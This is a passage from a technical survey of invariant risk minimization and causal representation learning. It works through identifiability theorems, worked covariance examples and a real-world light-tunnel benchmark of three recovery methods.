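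This predictor almost satisfies the IRM penalty because hardly any training examples fall in the second region. With 100 spurious dimensions of unit variance, it can match the best invariant predictor on all but about four in a million training examples. If a test environment is far enough from all the training environments, nearly every test example falls in the second region. If the spurious correlations in that environment are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of examples. IRM was designed for such environments, since ERM already does well close to the training data.

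The theorem proves that this predictor exists and scores well on the training objective, but not that training a neural network would find it. The same construction would work against almost any objective that depends only on the training data, so guarding against such predictors requires something else, such as restricting the functions the model can represent.

### How IRMv1 can miss the invariance

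Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can fail even with a single spurious feature and unlimited data. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, and code the label as 1 or −1. The digit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, while the colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in testing. The table gives the size of each prediction, whose sign always follows the digit. The loss is half the squared error.

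| Method | Digit and colour agree | Digit and colour disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original form | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does, and its test loss is higher. Its penalty is still zero because its errors cancel within each training environment. In the first environment, the correct predictions are 0.95 when the two bits agree and 0.38 when they disagree. IRMv1's predictions are slightly too large when the bits agree and too small when they disagree, so multiplying them all by the same number would not reduce the loss. In the second environment, the correct predictions are 0.93 and 0.50. The expected label given the prediction therefore differs between the environments,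 which the original form of IRM does not allow.

Adding training environments doesn't solve this problem if the colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. The failure affects only the predictors' confidence. All three trained predictors choose the label the digit indicates, so each would label 90% of test examples correctly. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these probabilities, IRMv1's test loss was about the same as ERM's rather than higher.

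Finite samples create another difficulty because the observed frequencies differ slightly from the true ones, so often no useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which the digit disagrees with the label 25% of the time. Changing the probabilities by at most half a percentage point made the constant prediction 0 the solution for infinite λ. Therefore, λ must be finite in practice, and they know of no principled way to choose it.

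Even the original form of IRM can select a poor predictor when more than one is invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each give an invariant predictor. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second's loss varies and can approach 0.50. If the second does better in the training environments, IRM selects it, although its worst-case loss is higher.

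### Risk extrapolation and other repairs

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a penalty on the variance of the losses across environments:

minimise over f: Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + λ · Var(Rᵉ(f))

In the two-bit example, this solves the problem. Apart from some predictors with higher losses, only predictors that ignore colour have equal losses in the two training environments. But the method can also penalise the causal predictor. If the severity of infections is harder to predict in one hospital than in another, the causal predictor's losses differ even though its coefficients are correct in both. The method also doesn't rule out a predictor that uses the sum of brightness and hue, because that sum is equally informative in both training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to this method and several similar ones.

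Ahuja and colleagues proposed another repair in 2021, which combines IRM with an information bottleneck that limits how much information the features can carry. The bottleneck can remove a spurious feature that only duplicates what the invariant features provide. In Colored MNIST, however, colour adds information about the label, so discarding it reduces training accuracy.

Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to its constraint. For squared error, the constraint is E[f(X)·Y] = E[f(X)²] in each environment. Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so the constraint doesn't hold any quantity constant between them. Their alternative requires E[f(X)·Y] itself to be the same in every environment. In the two-bit example, let a be the size of the prediction when digit and colour agree, and b its size when they disagree. The condition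 is then

0.70a + 0.10b = 0.65a + 0.15b

so a = b, and the predictor has to ignore colour. Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear predictors, their method removes every spurious feature if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, apart from exceptional cases. This is the same number of environments as in the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but the result holds for a wider class of data.

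However, their method assumes a different invariance from IRM, that the average prediction for a given label is the same in every environment. Hospitals 1 and 3 violate this assumption. For the causal predictor X₁, E[X₁·Y] is 1 in hospital 1 and 2 in hospital 3, because exposure is higher in hospital 3. Their method would therefore reject the predictor that IRMv1 was designed to find.

### Inferring which invariance holds

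In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) propose inferring the right invariance from the data instead of assuming one. Their method, SaCRL, covers three causal structures, each implying a different condition on the features.

| Structure | Medical example | What stays the same across environments |
|---|---|---|
| The target causes the features | Hospitals differ in how common a disease is, and the features are its symptoms | Distribution of the features given the target |
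| The features cause the target, and the environment affects the features | Hospitals differ in their patients' exposure to a virus | Distribution of the target given the features |
| The features cause the target, and the environment affects the target through a hidden variable | Hospitals differ in an unmeasured risk factor | Distribution of the features |

The second condition is a stricter form of the one IRM imposes, and the third is the matching condition from domain adaptation.

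SaCRL measures how strongly the current features violate each condition, using a statistic that is zero only if the relevant variables are independent. Call the three violations V₁, V₂ and V₃. The training objective combines the loss in the worst half of the environments with the penalty

−(λ/β) · log( exp(−βV₁) + exp(−βV₂) + exp(−βV₃) )

When β is large, this is close to λ times the smallest violation. Training starts with a small β so that all three conditions influence the features, then gradually raises it. Afterwards, the method selects the structure with the smallest violation. Constant features would satisfy all three conditions, but the prediction loss rules them out.

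Behnam and Wang prove that, under assumptions that include faithfulness, features that predict well can satisfy the condition of the true structure but not the conditions of the other two. They bound the probability of selecting a wrong structure by 6·exp(−nη²/(2048κ⁴)), where n is the number of samples per environment, κ is a constant of the statistic, and η is the smallest violation of a wrong structure's condition that predictive features can achieve. For κ = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound guarantees a 95% probability of selecting the true structure only with about a million samples per environment.

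Their simulations needed far less data. SaCRL found the true structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 samples in total, and in at least 95% with 5,000. On five tests based on published causal networks, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs, but none of these tests had the first structure. In simulations with the second structure and 2,000 samples, accuracy was 89% with three environments but only 71.5% with two.

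The table gives accuracy on unseen environments. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles.

| Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2% | 62.2% | 74.3% | 56.5% |
| IRM | 21.3% | 62.2% | 74.5% | 56.1% |
| Risk extrapolation | 24.3% | 62.0% | 73.6% | 55.9% |
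| SaCRL | 45.2% | 64.3% | 78.7% | 59.6% |

On Colored MNIST, every method scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and IRM scored far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for it. SaCRL selected the first structure in 92% of runs, so Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's low accuracy to imposing the wrong condition. This explanation is doubtful because the digit's shape satisfies all three conditions in Colored MNIST, and a method that enforced only the first structure's condition reached just 10.3%.

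The gains on the other three datasets are more encouraging, although Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight λ using accuracy on the test environment. On PACS, their test rejected all three conditions for every choice of training environments, so the gain does not show that SaCRL had found a true invariance. They obtained the results in the table by training a small network on top of a fixed, pretrained one. When they also trained the pretrained network, with photographs from PACS as the unseen environment, SaCRL lost its advantage, reaching 95.0% compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM.

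## Recovering hidden causal variables from interventions

IRM and its successors look for features that predict one target reliably. Causal representation learning instead tries to infer all the latent causal variables behind the data and the graph that connects them, so that the model can be used to answer questions about interventions on any of those variables.

The latent variables Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d) follow a structural causal model, and an unknown mixing function f turns them into the observed data, X = f(Z). In a picture of several balls, the latent variables could be the balls' coordinates, X the pixels and f the camera. Most theorems assume that f is the same in every environment and is invertible, so two different arrangements of the balls never give the same picture. Invertibility fails if one ball completely hides another.

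No method can recover Z exactly, because the pixels don't determine which ball is number one or whether its position is measured in inches or centimetres. If f can be any smooth invertible function, the rescaling can also be nonlinear, so a method may return the cube of a coordinate instead of the coordinate itself. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data cannot remove these ambiguities. The usual goal is therefore to recover Z up to relabelling and rescaling, so that each recovered variable depends on exactly one true variable.

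### Why one dataset is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a simpler problem in which the latent variables are independent, so there is no graph to find. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that even this problem has no unique solution from i.i.d. data if the mixing function can be nonlinear. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent N(0, 1) variables. Then (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 are too, and a mixing function that first recovers Z₁ and Z₂ from them can produce exactly the same data. The same problem arises for other continuous distributions, because an unrestricted mixing function can transform each variable into a normal one before combining them in this way.

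Causal links between the latent variables allow another wrong solution. Substituting the causal equations into one another expresses every latent variable as a function of the noise terms alone. A different model can therefore use the noise terms as its latent variables, with no arrows between them, and include the causal equations in its mixing function.

Suppose a laboratory records neither the exposure Z₁ nor the severity Z₂ of an infection, but only two blood measurements that mix them:

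Z₁ = N₁, Z₂ = Z₁ + N₂
M₁ = 2Z₁ + Z₂, M₂ = Z₁ + Z₂

N₁ and N₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting the noises gives M₁ = 3N₁ + N₂ and M₂ = 2N₁ + N₂. In the rival model, the latent variables are N₁ and N₂, and neither causes the other. Its second variable, N₂ = Z₂ − Z₁, is how much more severe an infection is than expected from the exposure. Both models give the same measurements for every patient, so no amount of data from this environment can distinguish them.

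Some soft interventions don't help either. Suppose a new drug works very unevenly and raises the variance of N₂ from 1 to 4. In the true model this is a soft intervention on severity, and in the rival it is a change in the variance of an independent variable. The two models again produce identical data.

A perfect intervention on severity does rule out the rival. If the experimenters assign severity at random, Z₂ no longer depends on Z₁, so the rival's second variable, Z₂ − Z₁, comes to depend on its first. In the rival, the intervention would therefore have to add an arrow, which the theorems do not allow.

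### The linear case

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, turn this idea into a method for models in which both the causal equations and the mixing function are linear. The method compares the inverse covariance matrices of the measurements across environments.

Each noise is a weighted sum of the measurements. In the example, N₁ = M₁ − M₂ and N₂ = −2M₁ + 3M₂. Let bᵢ be the column of weights for the noise of variable i, divided by that noise's standard deviation. With as many measurements as latent variables, the inverse covariance matrix without interventions is

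Θ₀ = b₁b₁ᵀ + … + b_d b_dᵀ

An intervention on variable i changes only its own equation, so it replaces bᵢ with new weights cᵢ and leaves the other terms alone. The difference between the two matrices is therefore

Θ − Θ₀ = cᵢcᵢᵀ − bᵢbᵢᵀ

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent. Each product on the right has rank one, so their difference has rank at most two. If variable i has no parents, it equals its own noise up to scale, both before and after the intervention, so cᵢ is a multiple of bᵢ and the difference has rank one. If variable i has parents, the rank is two, unless the intervention changes only the size of the noise.

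The table gives the matrices for the blood measurements, with a semicolon between rows.

| Environment | Covariance of M₁ and M₂ | Inverse covariance | Change in the inverse | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | [10, 7; 7, 5] | [5, −7; −7, 10] | – | – |
| Exposure: variance raised to 4 | [37, 25; 25, 17] | [4.25, −6.25; −6.25, 9.25] | [−0.75, 0.75; 0.75, −0.75] | 1 |
| Severity: assigned at random, with variance 1 | [5, 3; 3, 2] | [2, −3; −3, 5] | [−3, 4; 4, −5] | 2 |
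| Severity: noise variance raised to 4 | [13, 10; 10, 8] | [2, −2.5; −2.5, 3.25] | [−3, 4.5; 4.5, −6.75] | 1 |

An analyst who has the first three datasets, and doesn't know which variable each intervention targeted, can recover the whole model:

1. The second dataset gives a change of rank one, so its target has no parents. Both rows of the change are multiples of (1, −1), so this variable is a multiple of M₁ − M₂, which is the exposure.
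2. The third dataset gives a change of rank two, so its target has a parent. With only two variables, the parent must be the exposure.
3. M₁ − M₂ has variance 1 without interventions, so the exposure contributes [1, −1; −1, 1] to the inverse covariance. Subtracting this from the third dataset's matrix leaves [1, −2; −2, 4], which is the product of (−1, 2) with itself. The second variable is therefore a multiple of −M₁ + 2M₂, which is the severity.
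4. Subtracting the same contribution from Θ₀ leaves [4, −6; −6, 9], the product of (−2, 3) with itself. Hence N₂ = −2M₁ + 3M₂ = Z₂ − Z₁, which gives back the equation for severity.

This method gives wrong results when an intervention changes only the noise. In the last row of the table, such an intervention produces a change of rank one, so the method wrongly classifies severity as a variable without parents.

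With more variables, the method works through the graph from causes to effects. After finding a variable's ancestors, it projects them out of the remaining matrices, and the change from intervening on that variable then has rank one. Squires and colleagues prove that observational data and one perfect intervention on each latent variable identify the graph, the mixing function, the effect sizes and the intervention targets, up to relabelling and rescaling. There must be at least as many measured variables as latent ones, but the noise need not be normal, and the analyst need not know the targets or the number of latent variables.

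The rank condition also gives a partial test of the assumptions, because a change of rank three or more shows that an environment altered more than one latent variable.

### Why every latent variable needs an intervention

If the analyst has only the dataset from the intervention on exposure, the rival model with latent variables N₁ and N₂ still fits, because the intervention changes the variance of N₁ in both models. Squires and colleagues generalise this example, proving that d latent variables require at least d single-variable interventions in the worst case. If the d variables are measured, d − 1 interventions are enough.

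They leave partly open whether fewer interventions could be enough if the targets were better chosen. They show that the data identify the graph when there are two variables and an intervention only on the effect, but report preliminary computational evidence that the effect sizes and the mixing function remain ambiguous.

The blood measurements confirm this. Suppose the analyst has only the observational data and the dataset with randomly assigned severity. The combination 3M₁ − 5M₂ has variance 5 in both datasets. Without the intervention, M₁ equals −(3M₁ − 5M₂) plus independent noise of variance 5. With the intervention, M₁ is independent of 3M₁ − 5M₂ and has variance 5. Both covariance matrices therefore fit a model in which 3M₁ − 5M₂ causes M₁ and the intervention removes that effect. This model has the right graph, but both of its variables mix exposure with severity.

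If the interventions are soft and change not just the noise, one intervention per latent variable identifies only which latent variables are ancestors of which others. For example, in a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, the analyst could not tell whether Z₁ also affects Z₃ directly.

These results assume exact covariance matrices, and estimating those matrices well enough can take a lot of data. In simulations with five latent variables and ten measurements, Squires and colleagues used between 2,500 and 250,000 samples, and the errors fell as the number of samples increased. In a simulation based on data from lung cancer cells, some of the model's parameters were smaller, and they used between one million and 100 million samples.

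### Nonlinear mixing with normal latent variables

Covariance matrices of pixels lose this simple structure when the mixing function is nonlinear. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, compare probability densities instead. Their main theorem assumes that:

- the mixing function is smooth and invertible;
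- the latent variables follow a linear causal model with normal noise;
- each interventional dataset comes from a perfect intervention on one latent variable, which may change its mean or variance but does not fix it at a constant;
- every latent variable is the target of at least one intervention;
- the analyst knows which dataset is observational, but not which variable each intervention targeted.

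Under these assumptions, the data identify the latent variables up to order and scale, along with the graph and the targets.

The proof uses the logarithm of the ratio between the density of an observation in an interventional dataset and its density in the observational one. The mixing function distorts both densities by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the ratio depends only on the latent variables. When exposure's variance rises from 1 to 4, for example, the log ratio is

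0.375Z₁² − 0.69

This holds however complicated f is. Pictures with the same log ratio have the same size of Z₁, so the ratio reveals much about Z₁ even when f is unknown. In general, if we ignore changes in the mean, the log ratio is a quadratic function of the latent variables with matrix −½(Θ − Θ₀), which has rank one or two as before. Buchholz and colleagues use this structure to prove that any two models that fit the data have latent variables related by a linear transformation. Identification then follows from the linear theory.

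The assumptions about the interventions are hard to relax. If the interventions are soft and can change more than the noise, the data reveal only which variables are ancestors of which, even when the mixing is linear. Jiaqi Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result in 2023 for nonlinear causal models with polynomial mixing. If every intervention changes only the noise, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

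The theorem also fails if the noise can have any distribution. A sufficiently flexible mixing function can turn normal latent variables into almost any data, so a good fit to the observational data is no evidence that the true latent variables are normal.

A classifier trained to tell two datasets apart estimates the log ratio, which suggests a practical way to learn the latent variables. Buchholz and colleagues trained a neural network this way on simulated data with five latent variables, 100 measurements and 10,000 samples per environment. The recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. On simple computer-generated images of two, five and ten balls, the average correlations were 0.87, 0.94 and 0.89.

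All of these interventions shifted the mean of their target. In a linear test where interventions changed the variance but not the mean, the theorem still applied, but the neural network's average correlation was only 0.05. A version restricted to linear functions reached 0.90. Buchholz and colleagues attribute such failures to the shape of the training objective, which makes its best solution hard to find. Ordinary training may therefore not find the solution even when it is identifiable.

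### No assumed form for the equations

Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow both the causal equations and the mixing function to be nonlinear, without assuming a particular form for either. This generality requires stronger conditions on the interventions. For any number of latent variables, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each one, and the analyst must know which two datasets share a target. The theorem does not require an observational dataset.

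Suppose one experiment assigns severity from N(0, 1) and another from N(1, 1). Exposure and the mixing function are the same in both, so the log ratio of the densities depends only on the two distributions of severity and equals Z₂ − 0.5. A perfect classifier between the two datasets would therefore reveal severity. Comparing a single experiment with observational data is less informative, because the log ratio for the N(0, 1) experiment is Z₁²/2 − Z₁Z₂, which mixes the two variables.

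The theorem also assumes that:

- the number of latent variables is known, the graph is faithful and the mixing function is smooth and invertible;
- all densities are smooth and positive everywhere;
- the ratio between the two intervened densities of each variable always rises or always falls, as it does when two normal distributions differ only in their means.

If these conditions hold, the data identify the graph up to relabelling and each latent variable up to an invertible transformation. Because this transformation is unknown, an analyst cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention in the original units. But von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that it preserves an information-based measure of how strongly one variable influences another, so the analyst can still compare the strengths of causal links.

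For two latent variables, a dataset known to be observational and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover them, given a genericity condition. The condition is needed because the analyst does not know the intervention targets, so a rival model could swap them and attribute the intervention on the cause to the effect. It requires that intervening on the cause changes the average of some continuous function of the ratio between the effect's density under its own intervention and its original mechanism. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that only fine-tuned combinations of mechanisms violate this condition.

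This density ratio must also have a nonzero slope with respect to the effect at every point. Taken literally, this condition excludes linear models with normal noise, for which the slope is always zero somewhere. In the example, the slope of the log ratio is −Z₁, which is zero when exposure is 0. But the simulations used such models, and a network with the right graph and targets still recovered the variables, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

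Knowing which datasets share a target is a strong requirement. For single-variable interventions, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that this knowledge is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, up to relabelling. An experimenter who repeats one procedure at two doses may have it, but someone comparing hospitals or countries usually won't.

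### Changing several latent variables at once

Intervening on one latent variable at a time requires hundreds of experiments when there are hundreds of variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that targeting several at once reduces the number of experiments to about log d for d latent variables, as it does for measured variables, even if the analyst doesn't know which variables each experiment targets.

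The model is linear and has no measurement noise, and each experiment holds its targets constant. For any two latent variables, each must be a target in some experiment where the other is not. Four experiments are enough for six variables if each variable is a target in a different pair of experiments. Thirteen are enough for 1,000 variables.

A variable that an experiment holds constant adds no variation to the measurements, so the experiment's covariance matrix gives the space of measurement patterns that the remaining variables can produce. In the six-variable example, the variable that experiments 1 and 2 hold constant is the only one that varies in both experiments 3 and 4, so it produces the only pattern that experiments 3 and 4 share. Repeating this for each variable gives the mixing function. The analyst doesn't need to know the targets beforehand, because they can be worked out from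 the number of patterns that each group of experiments shares.

Finding the graph also requires an observational environment recorded at two noise levels. The ratio between a variable's two noise variances must be different for every variable.

Lee and colleagues also give guarantees for finite samples. Let n be the total number of samples, p the number of measurements and r the largest number of variables that any experiment leaves free to vary. Under further conditions that keep the matrices well behaved, the typical error in each column of the mixing matrix is at most a constant times

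√( r log(pn) / n )

The method recovers the exact graph, with probability at least 1 − 1/(pn), if the weakest causal effect exceeds a constant times √(d² log(pn)/n), where d is the number of latent variables and n is the number of samples. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling d or halving the weakest effect quadruples the samples needed. In an earlier guarantee for single-variable interventions, the error shrank only with the fourth root of n, so a hundred times more data would reduce it about threefold, compared with almost tenfold here. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it can't be used to calculate how many samples a particular study needs.

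The main limitation is that interventions must hold their targets exactly constant. An experiment that only reduces a gene's activity still lets it vary, so the gene's pattern would not disappear from the covariance matrix.

### Environments that nobody designed

Ng and colleagues allow an environment to change any number of mechanisms through unknown interventions, which can be soft or perfect, because differences between environments such as hospitals or countries don't come from clean experiments. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, and each latent variable is a function of its parents plus normally distributed noise. In a second version of their theorem, the size of the noise can also depend on the parents.

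The proof identifies a variable without children from the shape of the probability density. Suppose severity, Z₂, equals g(Z₁) plus normal noise of variance 1, where Z₁ is exposure and g is some function. The log density then contains Z₂ only through −(Z₂ − g(Z₁))²/2, whose second derivative with respect to Z₂ is −1 at every point. The second derivative of the log density with respect to Z₁ generally varies from point to point if g is nonlinear. After finding a childless variable and its parents, the method removes that variable and repeats the search among the rest.

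The theorem guarantees recovery of the full graph, but the method may recover a latent variable only as a mixture with those of its parents that also directly cause all of its children. Severity has no children, so its parent, exposure, meets this condition automatically, and the method might return Z₂ + Z₁ instead of severity. It would recover exposure up to rescaling.

The environments must also differ in sufficiently varied ways, which Ng and colleagues express as a condition on derivatives of the log densities up to third order. This excludes models that are linear in every environment, because their third derivatives are all zero. It also requires at least

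3d + 3m + t − 2s + 1

environments. To find m, ignore the arrows' directions and add a link between any two parents of the same child. Then m is the number of links, t the number of triangles they form and s the number of variables without children. Exposure and severity alone require eight environments. Ten latent variables require 56 if they form a chain, and 284 if every pair is connected. Few collections of hospitals or image sources are this large, so the theorem replaces an unrealistic assumption about the type of shift with a heavy demand on the number of environments.

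The table compares the theorems. All of them assume that no other hidden variable influences two or more of the latent variables and that the mixing function is the same in every environment.

| Theorem | Data required | Causal model and mixing function | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues, perfect interventions | Observational data and one intervention per latent variable | Both linear | Graph, and latent variables up to order and scale |
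| Squires and colleagues, soft interventions | The same, if each intervention changes more than the noise | Both linear | Ancestor relations only |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Observational data and one perfect intervention per latent variable | Linear model with normal noise, smooth invertible mixing | Graph, and latent variables up to order and scale |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Observational data and one perfect intervention per latent variable | No assumed form, but mechanisms must not be fine-tuned | Graph, and latent variables up to order and an invertible stretch |
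| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Two perfect interventions per latent variable, in known pairs | No assumed form | Graph, and latent variables up to order and an invertible stretch |
| Lee and colleagues | Observational data at two noise levels and about log d experiments that hold several variables constant | Both linear, no measurement noise | Graph, and latent variables up to order and scale |
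| Ng and colleagues | Many environments with varied changes of unknown type | Nonlinear model with normal noise, smooth invertible mixing | Graph, and latent variables up to mixing with some parents |

### What invariance can identify

*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) proves that invariant prediction, a seemingly easier approach, is not enough to find latent variables. The approach relies on the idea that only the right causes should predict a target equally well under every intervention. In the paper's setting, the target Y is observed directly and does not cause any latent variable. The learner gets data from unlimited environments, which set all the latent variables to every possible combination of values.

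Only one predictor of Y from X then has the lowest worst-case error, but it does not uniquely determine the latent variables. Suppose Y = Z₁ + noise. One network could represent the data by Z₁ and Z₂, and another by Z₁ and Z₂ + Z₁². Both would predict Y from Z₁ and so make identical predictions in every environment. Requiring Y to depend linearly on the learned variables does not remove this ambiguity, because it constrains only one direction in the latent space.

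Bing and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless if the only aim is to predict Y robustly. Robust prediction of a single target therefore doesn't require recovering the latent variables. Recovering them matters for other questions, such as what would happen to the rest of the system if someone changed Z₂.

Other kinds of invariance reveal more about the latent variables. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, by Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), considers groups of latent variables with a property, such as their distribution, that stays the same across a known set of datasets. An encoder that preserves this property and all the information in the group identifies the group, but not the individual variables within it. The theorem identifies variables without such a property only when they are independent of the group and the encoder keeps all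 the information in the data.

The result requires that any feature involving variables from outside the group break the invariance, which is a demanding condition. The blood measurements violate it if the noises are normal. Randomly assigning severity leaves the distribution of exposure unchanged, but Z₁ − 2Z₂, which is the combination 3M₁ − 5M₂ from the earlier rival model, also has the same distribution in both datasets, with mean 0 and variance 5. Matching distributions is therefore not enough to identify exposure.

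The shared property doesn't have to come from a real intervention. Yao and colleagues simulated a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ and gave Z₂ a new distribution while Z₃ continued to respond to the old value of Z₂, which no intervention on this causal model could produce. A method designed for interventional data still recovered Z₁ and Z₃ as a group. The learned features explained 86% of the variance in Z₁, 87% in Z₃ and 7% in Z₂. Recovering latent variables is therefore weak evidence that the assumed interventions took place. Inferring the arrows of the graph, however, usually does require causal assumptions about how the datasets arose.

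## Tests of causal representation learning on real systems

The theorems on latent variables describe what unlimited data would reveal if certain assumptions held. Testing how well a method works on real data requires comparing the variables it recovers with the true ones, which are rarely known for photographs or gene readings. Most tests therefore use simulations. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of realistic computer-generated images and videos, describes a dilemma between realism and precise evaluation in choosing test data. In *Causality meets reality*, an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind the benchmark, lead author Guangyi Chen says that the methods' applicability to complex real problems "has not been well tested".

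Simulations remain common in newer work. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) uses a simulated robot arm. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses CausalVerse because real datasets with known latent variables are hard to obtain.

### A light tunnel with five known causes

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoid this problem by using a physical device whose causes they control. A light source with red, green and blue LEDs sits at one end of a closed tunnel. The light passes through two rotating polarisers to a camera, and sensors along the way measure light intensity, electrical current and the polarisers' positions. The five causes are the brightness of each colour and the polarisers' angles, θ₁ and θ₂, which a method has to recover from the images and sensor readings.

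The physics is simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness settings until the camera overexposes, and the polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ accounts for the light that leaks through even when the polarisers are at right angles. This formula depends only on the difference between the angles. To find each angle separately, a method has to use the faint halo of light reflected off the polariser frames. The images do contain the information, because a small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the five settings in new images with an R² of 0.976. (R² is the share of a variable's variance that a prediction explains.)

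Unlike most simulations, the tunnel is noisy. The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second, and the camera and sensors add errors. The polarisers' positions change the relative strength of these disturbances, so the noise isn't simply added to a clean image.

To separate the effect of such details from other problems, Gamella and colleagues also ran each method on simulated data without noise. A neural network trained on earlier tunnel images took the five settings as input and produced the simulated images, and physical formulas produced the sensor readings.

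### Scoring the recovered variables and graph

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well a method recovers d latent variables. It pairs each true variable Zⱼ with a different recovered variable, choosing the pairing π that gives the highest average correlation:

MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(Zⱼ, Ẑ_π(j))|

A score of 1 means that every recovered variable is a rescaled copy of a true one. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the arrows that appear in either the recovered graph or the true graph but not both, so a reversed arrow counts as two errors and a perfect graph scores 0.

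### Results for three methods

Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, favouring methods with available code. The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues learns by distinguishing interventional from observational data. It received 60,000 images: 10,000 without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the mean of one setting. The settings followed a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, as the method assumes.

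CITRIS learns from sequences labelled with the variable, if any, that an intervention changed at each step. It assigns a group of learned features to each true variable. Ideally, each group predicts its own variable perfectly and the others not at all.

| Method and measure | Ideal score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, SHD | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
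| CITRIS, average R² for the assigned variable | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for any other variable | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where its five runs gave very different graphs. The method estimates a strength for every possible arrow, and the researchers kept as many arrows as the true graph has. That number is normally unknown, so the graph errors would probably have been worse in practice. With the number of arrows fixed, a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 2 means one arrow is in the wrong place, and 7.6 means almost four are.

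The multiview method compares different measurements of the same event to find the causes they share. When it compared the images with the current and light readings taken before the second polariser, it recovered the three colours fairly well. In a search over training settings, typical R² scores were about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. This was surprising because different colour settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates the method's assumptions.

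On a task that looks easier, the method didn't recover a polariser's angle from the images, even though one of the measurements was a sensor reading that follows the angle almost exactly. Its results on simulated data were about the same.

### Wrong assumptions or failed training

A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, or because training does not find a solution that the data would allow. The contrastive method's high score on simulated images shows that training can work with these five causes. Gamella and colleagues therefore attribute its failure on the real images to the mixing function, and specifically to noise, which they suggest may make the effects of interventions too hard to detect. Across 54 combinations of training settings tested on the real data, the average recovery score never exceeded 0.36.

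Noise is the most likely explanation, but the simulator also smooths away some of the fine detail in the halo, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would be a more direct test.

Noise cannot be the main reason for the other failures, because CITRIS and the multiview method did about as badly without it. The multiview method's image network can recover the angles, as it did so with an R² of 0.993 when the researchers trained it on labelled images. The method's problem therefore seems to lie in learning from shared information instead of labels. The cause of CITRIS's failure is less clear. The researchers left out a step that uses the true causes to choose between trained models, but scores recorded during training gave no sign that this mattered.

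Gamella and colleagues reproduced earlier experiments on simulated data and consulted the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods, which makes a simple programming error less likely. They still cannot rule out that a different network or more data would have helped. The results were also very sensitive to small choices. In early trials, for example, the contrastive method failed whenever the noise in the causal model had a nonzero mean, although its theory allows this.

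The test also does not show whether real causes follow the assumed kind of causal model, because a computer sampled the five settings from a model that the researchers wrote. They add that success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere, but that failure suggests a method will also fail on more complex systems. Even this second inference is uncertain, because CITRIS had done well on visually complex simulations, so a system that a physicist finds simple may still be hard for a learning algorithm.

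After discussions with Francesco Locatello, who helped develop the multiview method, the researchers corrected some statements about the mixing function and a metric. The published abstract states that all three methods fail to recover the causes, while the corrected one states that they fail to do so "consistently".

### Later work with the tunnel

No later method appears to have recovered all five causes from these images, though researchers have used the tunnel for tasks that don't require recovering them. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset to predict how a light sensor responds to red light when the polarisers' angles are hidden. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses tunnel images to test predictors built on CLIP, a pretrained image network.

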